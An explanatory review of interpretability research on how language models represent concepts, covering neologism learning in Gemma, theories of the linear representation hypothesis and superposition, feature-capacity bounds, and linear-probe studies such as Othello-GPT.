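Chess players can learn a concept from positions and good moves without having a name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that in other domains, people and machines will need new words, or neologisms, for concepts they do not share. In their example, calling a neuron that responds to a text's sentiment a "sentiment neuron" suggests that the machine's concept is the same as the human one, whereas a new word reminds people that it may differ.

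In their method, researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the starting vector that the model looks up for it. They put the word into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new word. Each request $x$ comes with a response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a response $y_r$ that does not. Training then looks for the embedding $E_w$ that minimises the average loss:

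$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the first response becomes more probable relative to the second. All other parameters stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

One of the first experiments taught Google's Gemma model a new word for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. If every number were equally likely on each guess, 10 guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the request made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

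Another experiment went in the opposite direction, from machine to human. Gemma rated its own responses, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they put "extremely" before the word in a request, Gemma rated the resulting responses 3.8 out of 5 on average. With "extremely not", the average was 3.2. In response to one of these negated requests, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe, which fits the low ratings it gives refusals. Training had included no negated requests, so the model had learned to use the word in a new grammatical setting.

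Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. A stronger model wrote responses that each showed one of seven concepts, such as flattery or brevity. The researchers trained a word for each concept on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples the word closed. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of that gap. The average over the seven concepts was 92%, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

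When Hewitt and colleagues trained the words with a loss that only made the good examples more probable, without a contrast, the average fell to 70%. Giving Gemma ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word closed 46% of the gap on five of the concepts, compared with 101% for the trained words. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 86% from examples in the prompt, so Gemma's poor result reflects the model as well as the method.

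### Asking the model what the word means

The model can also describe a word after learning it, which Hewitt and colleagues call self-verbalisation. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", though nobody had trained it on descriptions of the word. A description can sound right and still be invented, so in a test they call plug-in evaluation, the researchers replaced the word in the request with its description and measured whether the same behaviour followed.

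They collected two kinds of description, a list of synonyms and a single instruction that a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote from the answers to 12 questions. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each closed, starting with the concepts for which the instruction worked best.

| Concept | New word | Instruction from questionnaire | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
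| Wrong answer | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 |
| Short answer | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 |
| Long answer | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

The instructions worked well, but it is unclear how much this was due to Gemma's understanding of its own words. The questionnaire prompts included the new word, so Gemma could display the behaviour while describing it. Gemini could then have inferred the concept from how Gemma answered. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

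Some of the synonyms probably reflect the embedding that training started from. The researchers initialised the embedding for "like" with that of the word "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these synonyms made Gemma use "like" much more often. The flattery word started from the same embedding and produced "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique". These fit flattery better, but they also resemble "single".

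The strangest result involved the word trained to elicit single-sentence answers. Gemma's list of ten synonyms for it included "lack", along with a false explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect. Asking for "a record answer" left the length unchanged, so not every odd request has this effect. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, "lack" reproduced the terse tone of the training examples better than an explicit request for a single sentence.

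Plug-in evaluation therefore tests whether a description controls a model, not whether it informs a person. The word "lack" controls the model fairly well but doesn't tell a person what the concept is. According to the summary, nobody has worked out when self-verbalisation succeeds, but later work has adopted the technique. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), for example, uses nearly the same questionnaire.

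### Learning a concept or finding a name for it

Schut and colleagues required a student that had not already learned the concept. The neologism experiments mostly lack this safeguard. Gemma could surely flatter, refuse and write briefly before the experiments, so the new embedding may only have given it another name for something it already represented.

A less familiar concept in the study was a response to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference response. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for such a response, the trained word produced one 67% of the time, compared with 28% for examples in the prompt. They had trained this word together with words for short responses and for responses with many numbers, and they suggest that it got part of its meaning from short responses that were also probable under Gemini. Of the responses to the word alone, 63% were short.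 They argue that Gemma did not simply shorten its responses, because only 4% were short when they asked for probable responses with many numbers. But the share that were more probable than the reference also fell, to 24%, so much of the word's success may depend on the responses being short.

*Concept Tokens* (2026) separates known from new concepts more clearly, and trains the embedding on descriptions instead of examples. In one case, the training text was the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower, with the new word replacing the tower's name. In the other, the text described an invented "Austral Tower", about which the model had no prior information. The researchers then asked the model for summaries and analogies to test whether it could retrieve the facts and use the concept outside the text that defined it. Any correct fact about the invented tower must come from the new embedding,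 unless it was in the prompt or was a lucky guess.

### Transfer and linearity

When a learned word works, it shows that a single input vector can trigger the behaviour, but not that any layer represents the concept along a fixed direction. Every word in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, including ambiguous ones. "Bank" can have one vector and still stand for two concepts, which later layers distinguish using the rest of the sentence. The new embedding also passes through every nonlinear layer before it affects the output.

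Hewitt and colleagues combined words through grammar, by asking for an answer that was both one thing and another. The model's attention modules could combine the two nonlinearly, so these requests don't test whether concepts add. Even so, combinations worked less well than single words. Words trained with a single form of request closed 75% of the gap on average when the wording varied, but only 52% when a request contained two of them. Training on more varied requests raised these figures to 96% and 76%. A test of linearity would add the two embeddings to make one word and check whether the model's answers reflect both concepts, or double an embedding's length and check whether the behaviour becomes stronger.

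In the AlphaZero experiments, Schut and colleagues used a linear rule to select the prototypes, and students who trained on some of these positions improved on the others. This suggests that the selected positions share something learnable, which is slight evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. It doesn't show that a linear rule is the best one, because they did not compare these prototypes with ones chosen by a nonlinear rule.

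The lesson also doesn't show how the student stores what it learns. Training rewards the student network for matching the teacher's moves, and the network might do this using a direction, a curved arrangement or many separate rules. Researchers could check by fitting linear and nonlinear probes to the student before and after the lesson. They can't probe a grandmaster this way, and a grandmaster's improvement is evidence only that the examples were useful.

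## Mathematical theories of linear representation

The experiments on AlphaZero and Gemma tested particular vectors and words. They do not show why training would produce concept vectors at all, or how many of them one layer can hold. Researchers have studied both questions mathematically, which first requires a version of the linear representation hypothesis exact enough to prove or refute.

### One concept at a time

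Exceptions can't refute the weak version of the hypothesis, which says only that some of the concepts a network uses are directions, but a single exception would refute the strong version, which says that all of them are. As Smith points out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, finding many linear representations doesn't necessarily provide much support for the strong version, because researchers who search with linear methods will mostly find linear concepts.

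Lee and colleagues turn their proposal for local claims into a formal definition. Besides the model, the layer, the concept and a probability distribution $D$ over inputs, it specifies a measure of error $\ell$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $h(x)$ be the activation vector that the layer produces for input $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the correct value of the concept. The layer represents the concept linearly if there are weights $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

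$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; c(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, some linear readout must predict the concept with an average error no larger than the tolerance. This condition covers only whether the model forms a representation of the concept. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher must also specify an intervention, which is a rule for changing $h(x)$, such as adding a vector. The model uses the representation if the intervention changes its output as a real change in the concept would.

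Changing any of these items can change the conclusion. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes correctly identified whether a disc was black or white only 62% to 75% of the time, but whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent 99% of the time. The choice of data also matters. A set of word vectors called GloVe scored 75% on one test of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", but less than 30% on a larger test.

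Whether a layer represents a concept linearly can also depend on the tolerance. In the toy layer where only the product of the two coordinates identified French, a straight line still classifies three of the four points correctly. If the four points are equally common, this layer represents French linearly at a tolerance of 25% error but not at 20%. If $D$ contains no more inputs than the layer has dimensions, a linear readout can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

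### From next-word probabilities to directions

At the last layer of a language model, part of the hypothesis follows from the way the model computes probabilities. The model stores an output vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of each output vector with the final activation $h$ and converts the results into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

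$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot u_{y'})}$$

To compare two tokens, divide one probability by the other. The denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

So the difference between the model's logits for "queen" and "king" is the projection of $h$ onto a fixed direction, multiplied by a constant. This is true of any two tokens, even unrelated ones such as "queen" and "carburettor", so it can't be evidence that the model has a concept of gender. The empirical claim is that the directions for other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", are parallel to this one.

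Suppose that $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ is (0, 1) and $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$ is (0, 2). Adding (0, 0.5) to $h$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 0.5 and those of "woman" over "man" by 1. The odds grow by factors of about 1.6 and 2.7, so both pairs shift towards the female word. If the second difference were (1, 0) instead, the addition would leave the odds of "woman" over "man" unchanged.

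Park, Choe and Veitch built a theory on this calculation in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They define a concept as any factor that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes. They consider concepts with two values. If all the word pairs for a concept differ in the same direction, that direction is the concept's reading vector, $r$. The dot product of $h$ with $r$ then predicts which word of a pair the model prefers.

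"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" argues that this kind of reading vector isolates a concept better than a trained probe does. If French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness, but a vector computed from word pairs that differ only in language would not.

### The causal inner product

Changing a concept requires a second vector. Park and colleagues define the writing vector, $w$, as the direction between activations for contexts that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding $w$ should make the target concept more probable without affecting any causally separable concept, meaning one that can vary freely alongside the target. Gender and English-or-French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"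 cover all four combinations. English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not, since no word can be both French and Russian in this scheme.

A two-dimensional example shows why reading and writing vectors differ. Let the reading vector for gender be $r_G = (1, 0)$ and the one for French be $r_F = (1, 1)$. Adding $r_G$ to an activation raises both the gender score and the French score by 1. To leave the French score unchanged, the writing vector for gender has to be at right angles to $r_F$. Adding $w_G = (1, -1)$, for example, raises only the gender score by 1. Similarly, adding $w_F = (0, 1)$ raises only the French score by 1.

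An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is only one such rule. A causal inner product is one under which the reading vectors of all causally separable concepts are at right angles. In the example, this one works:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top M b, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product of $r_G$ and $r_F$ is now 0. Multiplying by $M$ turns $r_G$ into (1, −1), which is $w_G$, and $r_F$ into (0, 1), which is $w_F$. Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. Parallel word differences, probes and steering then all reflect the same geometry. Researchers can therefore also compute a steering vector from a list of word pairs, without finding pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one respect.

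To find $M$, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on a separable one. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. They had no principle for choosing among these, so they took the simplest, which sets $M$ to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using this inner product is equivalent to rescaling the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening.

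They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts such as gender, verb forms and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between the two words in each pair aligned with the concept's average direction much better than the differences between random words did. The French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the gender direction did not. Adding a small multiple of the gender vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "Queen" the most likely next word, and adding a larger multiple removed "king" from the top five.

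This last result comes from an intervention made after the final layer, so the change in log-odds is just the dot product of the added vector with the word difference. The result confirms that the output vectors have the right geometry, but it can't show that any earlier layer uses gender in its computations.

The method also covers only concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can correspond to several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

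### Right angles by default

Park and colleagues found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product, as the theory predicts. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that almost any vectors would be nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For Gemma-2B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02. Whitening brings the vectors even closer to orthogonal.

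The post supports this with experiments on the animal hierarchies from the 2025 extension. The same geometry appeared for categories made of unrelated objects, for random, untrained output vectors, and for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. So near-orthogonality is evidence of learned structure only if the angles are clearly closer to 90 degrees than chance predicts.

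The objection barely weakens the finding that word differences are parallel. If random vectors are nearly orthogonal, unrelated word differences should be too, so high dimensions make it more surprising that, for 26 concepts, the differences between paired words pointed the same way. Chance also doesn't explain why some concepts in LLaMA-2 weren't orthogonal. Concepts about verbs overlapped with one another, and capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns.

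### Why training might produce parallel differences

Elhage and colleagues argue that a neuron can read a direction in one step, which is a reason to expect linearity but not a proof. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, prove results for a simplified language in which a few yes-or-no concepts determine the next word, with exactly one word for each combination of values. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so either "king" or "queen" can follow. The model has no layers, only one adjustable vector for each kind of context and one for each word, and it computes probabilities with the softmax.

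The first result concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the trained model gives the same odds of female over male in all of them, whatever the other concepts are. Then $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ and $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$ have the same dot product with every such context's vector, so their projections onto the space spanned by those context vectors are identical. Earlier explanations of analogies between word vectors relied on similar assumptions about matching ratios. The equal-odds condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, but in real text the odds of female over male are different for midwives and monarchs.

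The second result does not need this condition, and it concerns contexts that do fix gender. After such a context, one word of each pair should have probability zero. The softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores of the two words apart. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the output vectors of a female word and its male counterpart, and let $h_f$ and $h_m$ be the vectors for contexts that fix the gender as female or male. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the loss:

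$$e^{-\Delta \cdot h_f} + e^{\Delta \cdot h_m}$$

This is the loss of a small classification problem, in which $\Delta$ must score $h_f$ positive and $h_m$ negative. According to a known theorem, gradient descent on such a loss gradually turns $\Delta$ towards the direction that separates the two with the widest margin. For example, if $h_f = (2, 1)$ and $h_m = (-1, -2)$, that direction is $(1, 1)$. This direction depends only on the contexts, so the differences for all word pairs end up parallel, whatever their initial values.

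Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the context vectors are trained together with the word vectors, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, the context differences align with the word differences. Reading and writing vectors then coincide without a special inner product. This may be why ordinary angles often seem meaningful in language models, although the training objective doesn't single them out.

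In simulations with three to seven concepts that depended on one another at random, difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. Jiang and colleagues also compared sentences with their translations in LLaMA-2. The French–Spanish difference between contexts aligned better with related word-based directions than with unrelated ones, but the alignment was weaker than in the simulations.

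The proofs identify a force that favours parallel differences, but they don't show how strong it is in a real model, where shared layers compute the vectors for all contexts, many concepts have no word pair, and the rest of the loss also has an effect.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give another argument for linearity in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that hidden variables, such as the objects in a scene, generate the data through a nonlinear process, and that a classifier then applies another nonlinear function to the data. They argue that if the combined map is invertible and every hidden variable matters for the classifier's task, the two nonlinearities cancel and the map from hidden variables to activations is linear. To illustrate this, they added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was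 close to the activations for a picture of both. This held over ten examples, but not for the raw pixels. Invertibility is a strong assumption, because a classifier can be expected to discard details that don't affect its answer.

A third possible explanation for linear representation is how often concepts occur together in the training data. Merullo and colleagues (2025), as described by Lee and colleagues, tested whether a linear map could turn a language model's activation for a subject into its activation for a related object. This tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, and to fail for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. Frequency might cause the linearity, or frequent pairs might differ from rare ones in some other way that explains it. Mapping one vector to another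 with a matrix is also a looser kind of linearity than representing a concept as a single direction.

### Proofs about the last layer, evidence from the middle

The results of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues depend on the softmax, so they apply only to the activation immediately before it. Experiments usually find the clearest linearity in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. In one 28-layer model, both methods worked best at layer 15 for concepts such as refusal and flattery. Several known nonlinear representations, by contrast, come from the last layer.

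Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. One possible reason is that the last layer only has to rank candidates for the next token. The sentiment of a whole review may be useful while the model is working out what to write, but it matters little once the next token is going to be "the". AlphaZero's imbalance score also became harder to read before the end of its trunk. The last layer's narrower task would explain why concepts become harder to read there, but not why they are linear in the middle layers, where only the informal argument that linear representations take little computation to read applies. A paper that cites the last-layer theorems to justify a probe in layer 15 is therefore relying on proofs that don't cover that layer.

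### More features than dimensions

A layer with $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. If a language model represents more than $d$ concepts as separate directions in that layer, some of those directions will not be orthogonal to each other. This limit holds for every inner product, including the causal inner product.

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

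$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \quad a_3 = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

The dot product of any two of the three feature vectors is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the activation is $a_1$, and the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative scores are interference. A threshold that replaces negative numbers with zero removes them, leaving the correct scores of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active, the activation is $a_1 + a_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$, and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The threshold removes the −1, but both active features still score 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are active, their vectors sum to zero, so the activation is the same as when no features are active.

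This arrangement is better than giving two features their own axes and dropping the third, provided that features don't occur together too often. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. Dropping the third feature gives an expected squared error of $p$, while the triangle gives $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. If each feature is active one time in ten, the errors are 0.1 and 0.0165, so the triangle is much better. If each is active half the time, they are 0.5 and 0.5625, so dropping a feature is slightly better.

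Elhage and colleagues found that small networks make the same trade when they learn by gradient descent. Their network compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and tries to rebuild the list as

$$x' = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b)$$

With five features and two dimensions, what the network represented depended on the features' sparsity, or how rarely they were active. When features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

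*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important and still finds an intermediate regime in which features overlap but the network drops some of them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that if the features use up all the available dimensions, they split into groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace, as the triangle is over the plane. All of this work concerns artificial data whose features the researchers chose. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

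### How many features a layer can hold

A high-dimensional space has room for far more concept directions than a plane does, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. This helps a network represent many concepts, but it also makes near-orthogonality weak evidence of learned structure.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Under linear representation, the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, $h = Az$, where $z$ lists the strengths of $m$ features. Under linear accessibility, linear probes can also recover every strength from $h$ with an error below $\varepsilon$. They then bound the number of dimensions $d$ that linear accessibility requires when at most $k$ features are active at once.

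| How features are read | Dimensions needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | $k \log(m/k)$ is enough |
| Linear probes | $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and at least $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ are necessary |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, and the second is new. The number of dimensions sufficient for linear probes follows from the size of random dot products. If $k$ features are active and each interferes with a probe by less than $\varepsilon/k$, the total interference stays below $\varepsilon$. Among $m$ random directions, the largest dot products are roughly $\sqrt{\log m / d}$, and setting this below $\varepsilon/k$ gives $d$ proportional to $k^2 \log m$. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that no other arrangement of directions needs far fewer dimensions, because with too few, some probe always picks up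 many other features that all push its score in the same direction.

Since $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, a layer can hold an enormous number of features. The number active together matters much more. With a million features and 20 active at once, the formulas give, leaving out constant factors, about 220 dimensions for the best nonlinear method and 5,500 for linear probes. With 40 active, they give about 400 and 22,000. These are not estimates for any real model, but they show how fast the number of dimensions needed for linear probes grows. Adding an offset and a threshold to the probes doesn't change this growth much.

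Later layers begin with a linear map, so a concept that only a nonlinear method can recover may be in the activations without being easy for those layers to use. The bounds, however, are for the worst case, in which any $k$ features may occur together. Real texts use far fewer combinations, so a model might need fewer dimensions.

Garg and colleagues also show that each feature's representation vector needs to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes, but not to their representation vectors. In the gender and French example, $w_G$ was orthogonal to $r_F$ but not to $w_F$. A narrow angle between two concept vectors therefore doesn't prove that the concepts interfere with each other in the network.

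Another problem with adding concept vectors is that sums ignore order. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* gives the example of the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, which have the same sum if each number has one vector. A separate vector for each number in each position would solve this, but the paper argues that for language, with every word in every grammatical role, the list would become impractically long. Storage may not be the obstacle, since going from 50,000 words to 50,000 words in 100 roles raises $\log m$ only from 10.8 to 15.4. But learning five million unrelated vectors would be wasteful, and the paper proposes that networks build them systematically by combining a vector for the word with a vector for the role.

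### Which representations count as the same

Lee and colleagues' definition specifies where to test a claim. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim must also specify which differences between representations are only differences in description. For example, rescaling the toy layer and adjusting the next layer to match changed the vectors but not the network's behaviour. If such a change makes a true statement false, the statement was not about what the network computes. In mathematics, a set of such changes forms a group, and the rule for how they affect each object is a group action.

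Different statements survive different changes:

| Changes that count as redescription | What they preserve | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Parallel lines | "Queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" |
| Rotation, uniform scaling and a shift | Angles as well | Gender and language are at right angles |
| Rotation and a shift | Lengths as well | Adding a vector of length 5 makes the model refuse |

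On this view, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, including that concepts are differences between activations, that linear probes can read concepts, that activations are sums of feature vectors, and that concepts occupy subspaces. These claims concern different mathematical objects, which transform in different ways, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Yao and colleagues give an example from work on refusal, where researchers added a vector to the activations and also removed its direction from them. Adding the vector depends on its length and removing its direction does not, but the researchers presented both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

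To specify a claim fully, one has to state the group of changes, the kind of object, the procedure that produces the object and the property it is supposed to have. The architecture partly constrains the choice of group, because it already allows some changes. For example, attention modules compare two positions by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves the output the same. So do paired changes that distort the vectors much more and alter the angles between keys, which means that the function the model computes does not determine those angles. Yao and colleagues point to a method that saves memory by discarding keys that are similar in angle, and that could therefore discard different tokens in two models that behave identically.

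Parallel word differences stay parallel under every change in the table, so they don't depend on how angles are measured. Consistent with this, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. Orthogonality does depend on the inner product, so the dispute between Park and colleagues and their critics over the causal inner product is about which inner product is right and what would justify it.

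Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network and its particular coordinates, but they point out that these angles may be accidents of a single training run. To draw a more general conclusion from an angle, researchers need to show that it stays the same when they retrain the network from a different random start, which they rarely do.

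## Reading concepts from language models with linear probes

For the layers before a language model's last one, the case for linear representation rests on experiments, and many of these use linear probes.

The oldest evidence that language models represent concepts linearly came from comparing word vectors, without a probe. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the differences between the vectors of related words in one language model were parallel, and researchers turned this into a test. To complete "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes woman − man + king and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Lee and colleagues cite a fall in the accuracy of GloVe word vectors from 75% to less than 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark of such analogies from 2016. Each word in GloVe also has the same vector in every sentence, so these analogies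 can't test concepts that belong to a whole sentence, such as whether it is true.

### How to build a probing study

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether Meta's Llama-2 models represent where places are. Their study follows the usual steps:

1. Collect inputs with known labels. One of their datasets contains 39,585 names of places around the world, each with its latitude and longitude.
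2. Run each name through the model and save the activation vector that one layer produces at the last token of the name. The model reads from left to right, so the vectors at earlier tokens can't reflect the whole name.
3. Find the weights $W$ that best predict the labels from the activations:

$$\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation vector for one place, and the same row of $Y$ holds its coordinates. The second term keeps the weights small.

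4. Use these weights to predict the coordinates of places that played no part in the fit. Gurnee and Tegmark scored these predictions with $R^2$, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero.

Testing a probe on held-out names is not very informative if those names closely resemble the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put New York locations that belong to one complex, such as the buildings of a university, either all in the training set or all in the test set. They did the same with songs, films and books by the same creator.

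### Controls for the probe and the text

Even when a probe scores well on new examples, it may have learned the task itself rather than read the concept from the model's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise. In the main task, the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

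A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, which used random labels, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was 26 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real task, but it also scored 92.8% on the control. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy.

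Selectivity also has problems, because memorising is easier when the activations make each word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe, which learned 74% of such random labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. The ideal solution is then simply to memorise each word's label, which makes the control quite unlike the real task.

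A control works better if it targets the shortcut that a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Its probes take a hidden state from the model's written reasoning and predict whether patching with it will succeed. Patches with earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

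Neither random labels nor an untrained network, the control that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero, shows how much of the answer is already obvious from the input. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring this directly. The floor is the score that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input, such as the letter sequences in a name, without using the model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's result is then

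$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For example, probes on scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, reached an $R^2$ of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered similar shares of the remaining range, 57% and 52%. A falling score can also mislead. In small transformers that Garg trained to combine the results of several studies, one probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a different kind of data. The representation had not become worse, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, as the data became less informative, and the probe still recovered about 80% of the range.

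### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out who owns a square therefore requires tracking the colour changes as well as the moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each record lists only the squares where players placed their discs, and nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. A version trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, which shows that the model hadn't simply memorised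 games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

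In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network for a different concept. Their probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move.

| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
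| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

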